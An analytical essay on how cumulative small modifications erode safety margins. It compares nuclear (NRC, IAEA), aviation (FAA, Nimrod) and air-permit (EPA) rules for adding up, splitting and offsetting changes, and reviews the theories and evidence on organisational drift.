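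This still gives much better protection than the dose test in 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC reviews all six requests, can see the trend, and can refuse any of them. But a refusal would depend on a reviewer's judgement that the plant had drifted too far, because the guide sets no numerical limit below 100.

An earlier draft put more weight on the total. One of its principles was that increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" should be small, as the staff told the commissioners (NRC, 1997). The corresponding principle in the 2018 edition mentions only the increases, and the cumulative effect appears separately as something to "track and consider". An operator whose six requests each added a little risk but together added a lot might have had more trouble getting approval under the earlier wording, depending on how the NRC interpreted "small".

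The guide also leaves out changes that operators make on their own authority under 10 CFR 50.59. These enter the total only if the operator updates its risk model to include them. An operator that follows the guide should do so, because the NRC expects the model to reflect the plant as it is built and run. If the operator overlooks a change, the omission will not show up in the list submitted with the next request, because that list covers only changes sent to the NRC.

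Some effects are difficult to include in a risk calculation. For example, present methods cannot explicitly calculate how an organisation's performance affects risk. The NRC's main concern about monitoring is that a change applied to a large class of equipment could cause more failures than predicted. If an operator tests hundreds of valves less often, a fault that develops slowly might affect many of them before a test finds it. The NRC therefore expects a slower, phased introduction when the uncertainty is high.

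### Why the NRC kept these numbers out of 10 CFR 50.59

When the NRC rewrote 10 CFR 50.59 in 1999, some commenters wanted the new rule to include the thresholds from Regulatory Guide 1.174, which already existed. The NRC replied that this would take a more fundamental revision.

Much of the difficulty comes from the rule's history. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1999 notice, the rule rested on a set of specified accidents, the safety equipment meant to handle them, and calculations of the resulting doses. A core damage frequency covers a much wider range of accidents, including ones in which several safeguards fail, and the calculation also counts the protection provided by equipment outside the safety systems. An operator therefore could not have applied the thresholds by slightly adjusting its existing safety analysis.

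A few commenters wanted to redefine which parts of a plant the rule covered, but suggested leaving that to a longer-term effort to base the rule more on risk. The NRC agreed and said it would return to the subject. Deferring the question was reasonable for plants whose safety case was not based on a risk model, but it left most unreviewed changes without any formal limit on total risk.

### A cumulative limit for newer reactors

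The NRC has now accepted such a limit for some new reactors in Regulatory Guide 1.261, issued on 11 June 2026 and announced in the NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026). The guide is for plants whose safety case comes largely from a probabilistic risk assessment and that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, such as gas-cooled and molten-salt reactors. The NRC offers this alternative because, in its view, the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 reflect an older way of licensing and "may not readily apply" to these plants.

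The guide is voluntary and does not amend 10 CFR 50.59. To use it, an operator must request an exemption from the relevant parts of the rule and propose a licence condition to replace them. The guide endorses, with some clarifications, the method in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024).

The method has nine criteria, and the operator needs approval for a change that meets any one of them. Part of the first requires approval if a change would take the plant past a cumulative risk target, even if each type of accident stays within its own target. NEI says this is meant to catch "an accumulation of changes over time" in which every change looked acceptable.

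In NEI's example, a new fuel design would release some radioactive material whenever the reactor reduced power quickly. Several kinds of fairly frequent event can cause this. Over a year, the releases would expose a person at the site boundary to a total of 110 millirem (thousandths of a rem). This exceeds the target of 100, so the operator needs approval.

That example adds up several events caused by one change, but the same target works for several changes. Suppose the yearly total starts at 60 millirem and four unrelated changes each add 12. The first three bring it to 96 without triggering this criterion. The fourth brings it to 108 and needs approval, although it is no larger than the others.

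Up to that point, the operator can use most of the available margin without a review under this criterion. Other criteria may apply earlier. One requires approval if a change makes an accident "risk significant", a category that starts well below the target for that accident.

For the most conservatively analysed accidents, however, the method keeps the older rule's allowance of 10% of the remaining gap. In another of NEI's examples, the dose from a ruptured steam generator tube rises from 2 rem to 3, against a limit of 25. The increase is allowed because 10% of the 23 rem gap is 2.3 rem. Seven successive increases, each the largest allowed, would raise the dose from 2 rem to about 14. The guideline in this example is also 25 rem, so it would not stop the increases any sooner than the limit would.

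A cumulative target is also only as reliable as the risk model used to check it. In the draft of *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025), NRC staff acknowledged that operators would need other controls to keep important equipment as reliable as the safety case assumed. They expected further guidance on maintaining risk models and monitoring plant performance.

### Margins that a risk model can miss

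A conventional risk assessment usually classifies each accident sequence as a success or a failure. If the emergency cooling works, for instance, the sequence may count as a success whether the fuel stays far below its temperature limit or only just below it. A change can therefore use up most of that margin without altering the core damage frequency.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency examined this problem in its Safety Margins Action Plan, which it completed in 2007. Operators were raising the power and extending the lives of their plants and using fuel for longer, often combining these changes at the same plant. Regulators wanted to know whether such changes could together erode margins in ways that analysing each one separately would not show.

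The plan's method combines a risk assessment with detailed simulations of the plant. For each accident sequence, analysts run the simulation many times with different values for uncertain quantities, such as pump flow or heat produced by the fuel. This gives the chance that the sequence exceeds a safety limit. They multiply that chance by how often the sequence occurs and add the results for all the sequences.

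In a hypothetical accident sequence that happens 100 times per million years, the emergency cooling works, but in the original plant the fuel still has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its temperature limit. Raising the reactor's power alone would increase this chance to 0.5%, as would accepting a lower cooling flow alone. With both changes, the fuel produces more heat and receives less cooling, and the chance is 3%.

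| Plant simulated | Chance of exceeding the limit | Expected number per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Higher power only | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Lower flow only | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Both changes | 3% | 3.0 |

These numbers are invented to illustrate why the simulation has to include both changes. Adding the separate increases would give 0.9 per million years instead of 3. A model that counted every sequence with working cooling as a success would show no increase.

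The agency then tested the method in a pilot called SM2A, whose report appeared in 2011. The pilot studied a hypothetical 10% power increase at Zion, a closed plant in Illinois. Analysts successfully applied the method to a realistic plant model, but the pilot cannot show how much margin operating plants have lost, because it covered only a hypothetical change at one plant.

The method also takes a lot of computing. A common statistical shortcut uses 59 simulations. If none of them exceeds the limit, analysts can be 95% confident that the true chance of exceeding it is below 5%. For the imaginary sequence above, that would rule out only frequencies above 5 per million years, so analysts using the shortcut could easily miss the increase from 0.1 to 3.

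### Reviewing the whole plant every ten years

A risk calculation includes only what the analysts know about. If they don't know that maintenance workers have put a scaffolding pole in front of a water spray, they will still model the spray as working. A periodic safety review is also meant to catch such problems, by examining the plant itself, its documents and the organisation that runs it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency describes the process in its safety guide SSG-25, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). The operator carries out the review and the regulator assesses it. The guide divides the work into 14 subjects, called safety factors:

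- the plant: its design, the actual condition of its equipment, the equipment's ability to work in accident conditions, and ageing;
- the safety analysis: specified accidents, probabilistic risk, and hazards such as fires and floods;
- experience: the plant's own safety record, and lessons from other plants and research;
- management: the organisation and its safety culture, procedures, human factors, and emergency planning;
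- the plant's radiological effect on the environment.

The operator compares the plant with current safety standards and practices as well as those it was originally licensed under. This differs from every comparison described so far for nuclear plants. A plant that has not changed since it opened could still do badly, because knowledge and standards have advanced.

After studying each subject separately, the operator makes a global assessment of all the findings. Two weaknesses that seem tolerable in separate reports may be serious in combination. For example, one team might find that a pump is ageing faster than expected, while another finds that the procedure for a rare accident now relies on that pump. The operator then proposes improvements and a timetable for them.

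SSG-25 recommends an interval of about ten years, partly because modifications can accumulate over that time until they affect safety or make the plant's safety documents hard to use. Ageing may also have become noticeable by then, and standards, staff and the plant's surroundings may have changed. European Union law requires a reassessment at least every ten years. In the United States, federal rules require many chemical plants to do a narrower task, updating their hazard analyses, every five years.

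Ten years is still a long time between reviews if changes are frequent. By the earlier arithmetic, a plant that gave up 4% of its current margin each year would lose about a third of its original margin before the next review. Periodic review therefore works better as a supplement to controlling individual changes than as a replacement for it.

### The American objection

The United States does not require periodic safety reviews of this kind. The NRC argues that it oversees plants continuously. It bases inspectors at each site, studies incidents across the industry and can order improvements when it learns of a new problem. If this works well, a review every ten years would mostly repeat what the NRC already knew and take engineers away from fixing known problems.

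When an American plant applies to extend its original 40-year licence, the NRC carries out a large review that concentrates on how the operator will manage ageing, especially in long-lived parts such as the reactor vessel. The review does not reopen the whole design because the NRC concluded, when it wrote the renewal rule in the 1990s, that its normal oversight already kept the existing safety requirements adequate, apart from certain effects of ageing.

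Continuous oversight can still consist of many separate examinations without anyone examining the whole plant. An inspector may check a modification, and a specialist may study a type of pump failure, but neither has to assess how far the plant differs from its original design or from current standards. The NRC's rules also make it harder to close a gap with current standards. Before requiring an improvement, the NRC must generally show that it would bring a substantial safety benefit that justifies the cost, unless the improvement is needed for adequate protection or compliance with existing requirements.

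The NRC has sometimes made broader comparisons. In 1977 it began comparing some of the oldest plants with the standards of the time. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, it told operators to reassess their earthquake and flood hazards using current methods. The 2012 case supports both sides, because the NRC acted without waiting for a scheduled review, but only after an accident abroad. Under SSG-25, every review cycle would include such a reassessment.

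SSG-25 allows a country to use other arrangements if they have enough scope, depth and rigour to achieve the same result. The American system largely meets that standard for individual safety problems. It is less convincing on accumulated changes, because 10 CFR 50.59 does not require anyone to add them up and Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies only when an operator asks for approval.

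## Whether small changes add up to danger in practice

The United States can manage without regularly adding up the unreviewed changes at nuclear plants if their combined effect is rarely dangerous. Supporters of incremental comparison believe it rarely is, because conservative limits leave room for many small changes and stop a series of them before it causes harm. Critics reply that people get used to each new state of a system and stop noticing how much it has changed overall.

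The supporters can cite long experience. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, told the NRC's commissioners that the rule had preserved safety margins "where implemented properly". Operators had used the rule for more than 30 years by then, and NRC staff had concerns about only a small share of those uses. Inspections also showed that operators' evaluations had improved since the industry published a manual in 1989.

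This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If a plant did lose margin, the staff could say that its operator had not implemented the rule properly. The staff also counted a margin as reduced only when a change took the plant past a limit that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had accepted, so losses within the limit did not count. Yet in 1998 the NRC described the rule's aim as maintaining the level of safety documented in "the original licensing basis", which is more demanding than staying within a limit.

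### Theories of drift

The critics' basic picture comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who set it out in 1997. He described an organisation as working within three boundaries. Beyond one it goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the last it is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Both push the organisation towards the safety boundary, a movement Rasmussen called migration. People notice cost and effort every day, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they have crossed it.

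Rasmussen also argued that backups hide this movement. Weakening one layer of protection usually has no visible effect, and how close one person's decision comes to the boundary depends on what others have done to the other layers. The two engineers who each serviced a pump less often were in this position.

Forbidding every departure from the rules would not solve the problem. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online teaching text, explains that written procedures are always incomplete and that staff sometimes have to depart from them to get the work done.

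The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a related idea, the normalisation of deviance, by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers examined the damage, found reasons to accept it, and then treated similar damage as normal. In Vaughan's account they were mostly following NASA's procedures, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement.

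A record without accidents can be poor evidence of safety, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose an aircraft has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious fire on each flight, and five successive modifications each double that chance. If the fleet makes 1,000 flights after each modification, the expected number of fires is

1,000 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) / 100,000 = 0.62

and the chance of having had no fire at all is e^−0.62, or about 54%. The operator would therefore be more likely than not to reach 32 times the original risk with a clean record.

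Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, uses the term "drift into failure" for a slow movement towards the edge of safety under pressure from competition and scarce resources. The people taking each small step see it as normal. A well-known example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000 after the threads wore away in a poorly greased nut that helped set the angle of the tailplane. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the assembly about every 300 flight hours, but by the time of the crash the airline had extended the interval in steps to about 2,550 hours. Comparing this with the original figure would have shown a more than eightfold increase, which would have been a good reason to ask for evidence, although it would not have proved that the longer interval was unsafe.

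### The problem of hindsight

All these accounts work backwards from accidents. An investigator who knows how the story ended can pick out the steps that led there and ignore the many others that led nowhere. Imagine 1,000 plants, of which 900 have been through a long series of small changes:

| Plants | Accidents | No accident | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long series of small changes | 9 | 891 | 1% |
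| Few changes | 1 | 99 | 1% |

In this example, a long series of changes makes no difference to the risk of an accident. Someone who studied only the ten accidents could easily conclude that such changes are dangerous, because a long series of them preceded nine of the ten.

Dekker concedes much of this, noting that organisations reveal "messy interiors" whether or not they are heading for an accident. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who study bias in safety management, make the related complaint that people often explain accidents in a way that fits the safety theory they already held, so even a major accident may not prove the theory wrong. The theory of drift is particularly open to this objection because almost any organisation has changed gradually in some respect.

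One reply is to study decisions as they looked at the time. Dekker (2002) gives investigators a method for reconstructing why people's actions and assessments made sense to them before anyone knew the outcome. Vaughan relied heavily on documents that NASA staff had written before the Challenger accident. Investigators who work this way are less likely to invent a drift that nobody could have seen, but they still lack evidence about the 891 plants that changed gradually without an accident.

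### Experiments on gradual change

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because researchers randomly assign people to see either a gradual or an abrupt change. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested whether people accept others' misconduct more readily when it grows slowly.

Participants looked at pictures of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money it contained. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. Both groups saw the same estimates from then through round 16.

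In the first study, approvers received 4% of every estimate they approved, or 56 cents for an estimate of $14. A computer checked one approval in ten at random and fined the approver $5 if the estimate was too inaccurate, so approving such an estimate cost an average of 50 cents in fines. Someone who knowingly approved a false estimate of $14 could therefore expect to gain about six cents.

The later studies varied the task and the payments:

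| Study | Participants | Payment for judging estimates | Approved $14 after gradual rise | Approved $14 after abrupt jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Share of approved estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | Share of approved estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

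The effect in the first study was large, about 0.86 standard deviations. The fourth study most resembles an honest inspector's work, because participants earned money only by being right.

In the second study, participants made their own estimates after judging twelve from other people. These averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. Gradual exposure seemed to change what people believed, but only by about a quarter of the distance from the abrupt group's average to $14. In the third study, the gradual group also decided faster, averaging 5.6 seconds compared with 7.4 for the abrupt group. Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that participants partly failed to notice the problem.

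In the first study, the share of the gradual group that approved the estimate rose from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, when the estimate was a cent lower. A slow loss of sensitivity does not explain such a sudden jump, because by round 11 this group had already seen seven estimates that were more than 10% too high. Gino and Bazerman suggested that participants might have been rewarding small violations or becoming less sensitive to repeated ones.

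The critics can no longer rely on the paper. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stood by its claims, in a statement on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's co-authors record the sources of the data in their joint papers. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, and it did not confirm the original result. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. His statement doesn't give the replication's sample size or effect size, so it is unclear whether the effect is absent or just smaller than the paper reported.

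Other experiments examined people's own misconduct, with conflicting results. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen, Righetti and Van Lange, 2017) reported four studies in which people were more likely to pay a large bribe when they could do so immediately than when they had to build up to it gradually.

The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes the first study, in which 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for contracts. Some could invite a public official on a private holiday, which guaranteed them an advantage in later rounds. Others could start with a banquet, which gave them the advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then add the holiday. Both routes cost the same in total. Going straight to the holiday was more popular, both in this study and when the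 researchers used real money and real opponents.

The paper, as quoted in Broadly, reports that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher on the abrupt route than on the gradual one. If 20% of people paid the large bribe on the gradual route, for example, about 55% would have paid it on the abrupt one. A likely reason is that the gradual route required two dishonest acts instead of one, which gave people an extra chance to stop. A rule that sends every step to a reviewer gives the reviewer the same kind of extra chance.

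Big Think reports the opposite pattern for cheating on paid problems. When the reward rose over three rounds, about 60% of participants cheated in the last round for $2.50 a problem, compared with about 30% of those who had no earlier opportunity to cheat. However, half of the first group had already cheated in the first round for 25 cents, so most of the gap was there from the start. *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by Welsh and colleagues, attributes this kind of escalation to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards do not apply. But *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports a slight decline in dishonesty over time in one experiment, and suggests that the way participants earned their rewards may explain why earlier research found an increase.

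One study tested finance professionals, who are closer to the people who run and check real organisations. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) asked 65 company controllers and 69 executive MBA students to decide whether to overstate earnings. Breaking a minor rule first did not make participants more willing to overstate earnings, and it made them less willing when the chief financial officer was unkind and aggressive.

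Auditors who then assessed the same scenario rated the risk of fraud higher if the chief financial officer was aggressive, but did not react to the earlier violation. They may have been right to ignore it, since it had not led to more misreporting, so their lack of reaction is not clear evidence of the inattention that the critics fear. The study compared people who had and had not broken a small rule, so it does not test whether a reviewer overlooks a decline in many steps.

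These experiments also mostly concern temptation. An engineer reviewing a new pump usually has no wish to cheat, works with colleagues and written criteria, and may see the next related change years later. The experiments therefore provide little evidence either way about change control.

### Millstone: a report that no longer matched the plant

In 1995 the NRC recognised that the operator of Unit 1 at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had been refuelling the reactor in a way that its safety analysis report did not allow for. The report assumed that a normal refuelling would move about a third of the reactor's fuel into a storage pool, but the operator had routinely moved all of it. Used fuel keeps producing heat, so the pool's cooling system had to remove more heat than the normal analysis assumed.

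The discovery led NRC staff to examine how operators used 10 CFR 50.59 in general. Thompson reported that operators had not always kept their safety analysis reports up to date, and that the NRC had not adequately enforced their duty to do so. Some operators had modified their plants in response to new requirements without adding the modifications to the reports.

These omissions mattered because 10 CFR 50.59 at the time covered changes to the plant "as described" in the report. Suppose an operator installs an extra battery after the NRC identifies a new hazard, but never adds the battery to the report. Ten years later, an engineer wants to replace it with a smaller one. The report does not mention the battery, so the engineer may conclude that the rule does not apply. The operator can then reduce the protection without assessing the change under the rule.

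The staff also worried about defects that operators left unrepaired. They proposed that if an operator passed up the first suitable opportunity to fix a defect, it should count as a de facto change and need an evaluation. Otherwise, unrepaired defects could move a plant away from its approved design. The staff were also concerned that operators might delete information from the report because they considered it unimportant. They held that operators could remove material only as a direct result of a change to the plant or its procedures.

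A running total of approved and recorded changes would probably not have caught the refuelling practice at Millstone, because it would have relied on the same incomplete records. A cumulative comparison would have worked only if someone had compared the original analysis with what workers actually did during refuelling. An incremental comparison based on accurate information would also have worked if the operator had treated the full transfer of fuel as a change.

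The case documents a growing difference between a plant and its description, but not an accident caused by that difference. The staff recommended clearer guidance and told the commissioners that changing the rule might resolve some of the problems, but they did not conclude that the rule had failed. The case partly supports the supporters' view, since the safety margins may well have absorbed the extra heat. But before anyone noticed the difference, the operator could not have relied on the report to show how much margin was left.

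### Nimrod: three modifications and a fire

In September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a British patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), the lawyer who led the official review, called it "an accident waiting to happen" in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*.

The review's summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blamed design flaws introduced at three stages:

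- In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could restart an engine in flight.
- In about 1979, British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit, which took hot air from the same duct system.
- In about 1989, British Aerospace installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the review and an earlier military inquiry both found that the hot ducts had ignited the fuel. The review also cited new evidence that the fuel had overflowed, which would link the fire to the refuelling equipment. On this account, the 1969 and 1979 modifications provided the ignition source, and the 1989 modification helped provide the fuel.

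This resembles the interaction between the two pumps, but the review found a design flaw at each stage. Nimrod is therefore not a clear case of changes that were acceptable separately and dangerous only together. Better scrutiny of a single modification might have prevented the fire.

A proper incremental comparison could have revealed the danger in 1989, because the hot ducts were already part of the aircraft. The engineers needed to ask where overflowing fuel might go and what it might touch. A comparison with the 1969 design would have drawn attention to the ducts added since then, but the original cross-feed duct would have counted as part of an accepted aircraft. Whether anyone traced the fuel's possible path therefore mattered more than the choice of reference point.

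The Nimrod later received something close to a full review when its safety case, a structured argument that the aircraft was safe to operate, was prepared between April 2001 and March 2005. This work was supposed to identify such hazards. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the official review's verdict that it cost more than £400,000, was "riddled with errors" and missed the main dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

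In November 2004, while work on the safety case was under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The official review said this should have been a "wake up call". SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes the weak response to incidents in earlier decades as normalisation of deviance. That description fits the assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway", although the review also found incompetence, which can be explained without a theory of drift.

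So even an examination of the whole aircraft can fail if the examiners have already decided that it is safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, later presented the Nimrod example to the British nuclear industry, which also relies on safety cases. The Ministry of Defence's equipment organisation, DE&S, considers the creation of an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, one of the Nimrod review's most important results.

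### The cases that nobody investigates

Official investigations can establish that a plant or aircraft moved away from its approved description, and sometimes how this contributed to an accident. They cannot establish how often a similar series of changes does no harm, because nobody investigates an uneventful series. Many aircraft with good safety records, for instance, have as long a line of predecessors as the Boeing 737 MAX. The Nuclear Energy Agency's method of calculation can estimate how several changes would combine at a particular plant, but not how often operators make dangerous combinations.

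A better study would choose plants by how far their calculated margins had moved since licensing, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Serious accidents are too rare for a useful comparison, so researchers would have to count smaller events, such as failures of safety equipment. Records American operators already produce could supply some of the data, though they have the gaps that Millstone exposed.

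To interpret the results, researchers would still have to separate the effects of the changes from the effects of the conditions that prompted them. An operator might make many changes because its plant was old and unreliable, or because it had the money to replace worn equipment.

Some spaceflight research already covers missions that did not end in disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations find it hard to learn from events in which luck helped prevent a failure, because managers count them as successes. Their argument resembles Vaughan's explanation of Challenger, but it does not depend on an accident having followed.

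Later work tested part of this idea on records of problems during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA was better at recognising near-misses when its leaders stressed the importance of both the project and safety. The critics are therefore probably right that organisations can overlook warnings, but how much they overlook seems to depend partly on how they are run. The records track how NASA classified individual problems, so they cannot show whether missions became more dangerous as small design changes accumulated.

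## Splitting, grouping and offsetting changes

The Nimrod's three modifications were about ten years apart and each had its own purpose, so someone would have had to decide that they belonged together before assessing their combined effect. Any cumulative comparison needs rules for which changes to combine, whether an improvement cancels an earlier reduction in safety, and when the count starts again. Regulators have set these rules differently, and a lenient rule on any one of these points can make a strict threshold ineffective.

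### When several changes are really one

A company can try to stay below a threshold by dividing a large change into small ones. In the nuclear dose test, an increase of 40 rem needs approval, but two increases of 20 rem may not. Filing the two separately is evasion if they belong to one project, but not if they are unrelated and years apart, even though the dose ends up the same in both cases.

Under FAA guidance, changes are related if one cannot exist without another or is a prerequisite for it. Suppose a manufacturer lengthens an airliner's fuselage to carry more passengers. This makes the aircraft heavier, so it may need more thrust. The FAA assesses these changes as one group. The group also includes a new cabin interior, because a longer cabin affects how people get out in an emergency. A more modern cockpit fitted at the same time is a separate change, because the extra passengers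 do not require it.

If the manufacturer plans to make these changes one after another, it should tell the FAA in its first application and describe their combined effect, so that the FAA can classify the whole sequence and not just the first step. If the FAA later recognises an application as part of a sequence, it re-evaluates the changes as a group.

This duty applies to planned steps. By counting earlier increases, the FAA treated a 5% weight increase as 12%, and this method also covers steps that nobody had planned. A regulator that has only a rule against splitting will therefore still miss gradual drift.

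Splitting is harder to spot when other companies modify the aircraft under supplemental type certificates. A firm might sell a larger engine under one certificate and the stronger mounting it needs under another. The FAA's advisory committee said in 2024 that certificates that can only be used together must be evaluated as one change, and that considering them individually is not an appropriate way to reduce their apparent impact. If each modification can stand alone, the installer is responsible for checking that they are compatible, but may have designed neither.

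In comments on the 1999 rule, the nuclear industry asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to allow more grouping. It wanted operators to be able to evaluate several changes together if one change made the others necessary, if together they addressed a single problem, or if the operator had planned them as parts of one project. The last criterion is much looser than the FAA's test, because an operator can put almost anything into a project plan.

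The NRC worried that a favourable part of a combined change could offset an unfavourable part, so that the whole change escaped review. It thought its final rule had removed much of this danger, partly by setting out how operators should evaluate changes to calculation methods and to the plant. It agreed with many of the commenters' ideas but left the details and examples to later guidance.

Companies therefore gain by separating two changes that both reduce safety, and by combining a change that reduces safety with one that improves it. A rule that only forbids splitting does not prevent such combinations.

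### Should an improvement cancel a reduction?

Nuclear operators complained, reasonably, that the dose test gives no credit for improvements. In the earlier filter example, the operator needed approval to reach 55 rem only because it had first cut the dose from 50 to 25. A manager who understood the test might put off buying the filter until the plant needed the extra room, leaving the plant's neighbours without the filter's protection in the meantime.

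Giving credit for the filter would remove this incentive. But the neighbours' calculated dose would then rise from 25 rem to 55 without a review. Without a time limit, an operator could also use the credit decades later, when nobody remembered why the filter was there.

The gain and the loss in this case affect the same dose in the same accident, so a net figure is meaningful. A net figure is less meaningful when they affect different protections. In one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's examples, a cooling system supplies 400 gallons of water a minute, of which 100 go to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps and 300 to a heat exchanger that helps cool the reactor down. A new type of seal needs an extra 25 gallons a minute, which the operator takes from the heat exchanger.

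The total is still 400 gallons, so a running total of cooling flow would show no change, but the heat exchanger has lost about 8% of its supply. The NRC expects the operator to analyse whether 275 gallons are enough, even though the seals receive more water. If they are enough, the criterion on barrier limits does not require approval for the change.

Averages can also hide a loss. Suppose a modification halves the frequency of an accident but doubles its dose from 10 rem to 20. The average dose per year stays the same, but anyone exposed in an accident receives twice as much. Because the NRC has separate criteria for frequency and consequences, the lower frequency does not offset the higher dose. With a limit of 25 rem, the dose criterion would allow an increase of only 1.5 rem, so the operator would need approval.

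A safety improvement can also introduce a risk. The NRC describes an operator that prepares for a total loss of power by connecting an extra diesel generator to the circuits that feed safety equipment. The new connection might make those circuits more likely to fail. The operator has to evaluate this change like any other, even though an NRC requirement prompted it.

In aviation, a change can move an aircraft away from its original design and make it safer at the same time. The FAA's committee found supplemental certificates that raised the horsepower of small airplanes by 73% to 188%. Under the committee's proposed test, such an increase could count towards requiring a new type certificate, even though the extra power sometimes helps the pilot climb clear of obstacles. The committee wanted changes that improve safety margins to be eligible for relief. Relief seems better than subtracting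 these changes from the count, because the airframe still has to carry the bigger engine, and whoever modifies the aircraft next needs to know that.

Undoing a change does not always restore the earlier position. According to the FAA, removing a modification may itself be a significant change if removal instructions and the rules for the aircraft without it were not established when the modification was approved.

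### Air pollution: two steps and a five-year window

The American rules on air-pollution permits cover all these points explicitly. Under the New Source Review programme, the owner of a large factory or power station may need a permit before modifying it. In areas that meet national air-quality standards, a major permit requires the best available pollution controls. These can be expensive, so owners have a strong reason to keep modifications below the threshold for a major permit.

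The regulations define a project as a physical change to an existing major source of pollution, or a change in how its owner operates it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies a test in two steps, which EPA (2025) restated:

- Step 1: does the project itself cause a significant increase in emissions of a pollutant?
- Step 2: does the site as a whole have a significant net increase in that pollutant, once other recent projects are included?

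The owner needs a major permit only if both answers are yes. The EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) explains that step 2 covers increases and decreases over a five-year period. Changes can offset each other only if they involve the same pollutant and site and happen at roughly the same time, so a cut in sulphur dioxide cannot cancel a rise in nitrogen oxides.

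Suppose an increase counts as significant at 40 tons a year. A factory adds a furnace that emits 30 tons and a dryer that emits 25. Two years ago an unrelated project added 15 tons, and at some point the owner closed a boiler that had emitted 35. The result depends on how the factory counts:

| How the factory counts | Step 1 (tons) | Step 2 (tons) | Major permit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace and dryer as separate projects | 30 and 25 | Not reached | No |
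| One project; boiler closed four years ago | 55 | 55 + 15 − 35 = 35 | No |
| One project; boiler closed six years ago | 55 | 55 + 15 = 70 | Yes |
| As above, but the project also removes an old dryer that emitted 20 | 55 − 20 = 35 | Not reached | No |

The top row shows a weakness in the design. Because a project has to pass both steps to need a major permit, the five-year total can only exempt a project that is significant by itself, not require a major permit for a series of smaller ones. Five unrelated projects of 35 tons each, all within five years, would add 175 tons without a major permit, although some might need a minor permit from a state. The FAA avoids this by adding earlier increases before it decides whether a change is significant.

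Much therefore depends on whether the EPA treats two activities as one project. Its policy is to combine them if they are "substantially related", technically or economically. Happening at the same time is not enough. The EPA presumes that activities three or more years apart are separate, though evidence of a phased investment plan can overturn this. It measures the gap between the permit dates or, if there are no permits, between the dates construction starts.

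The EPA reasoned that the longer the gap between changes, the less likely the owner was to have deliberately split a project. It also wanted the period to fit industry's construction cycles, and cited a comment that power companies schedule major turbine shutdowns every four to five years. But a company that did half of a job in one such shutdown and half in the next would be presumed to have carried out two separate projects, and a regulator would need evidence of the overall plan to show otherwise.

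The EPA had taken a wider view in a 1993 memorandum about a 3M research site in Minnesota. It said that the plant's overall research activity mattered even if the company had conceived and funded each project separately, which came close to a cumulative comparison. The EPA later worried that people could read the memorandum to mean that almost any two activities at a site were related. In 2006 it proposed writing criteria into the regulations, but it dropped the proposal because it could not draw a clear line. The "substantially related" policy dates from 2009, took effect in 2018 and still leaves each case to judgement.

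The bottom row of the table reflects a change that the EPA made in a 2018 memorandum and confirmed in a 2020 rule. Owners can now subtract a project's own decreases at step 1. Previously, step 1 counted only increases, so this project would have scored 55 and gone on to step 2. The total there would have been 55 − 20 + 15 = 50 tons, enough to require a permit. Under the current rule, the project scores 35 at step 1 and doesn't go on to step 2, where the 15 tons from two years ago would have been added.

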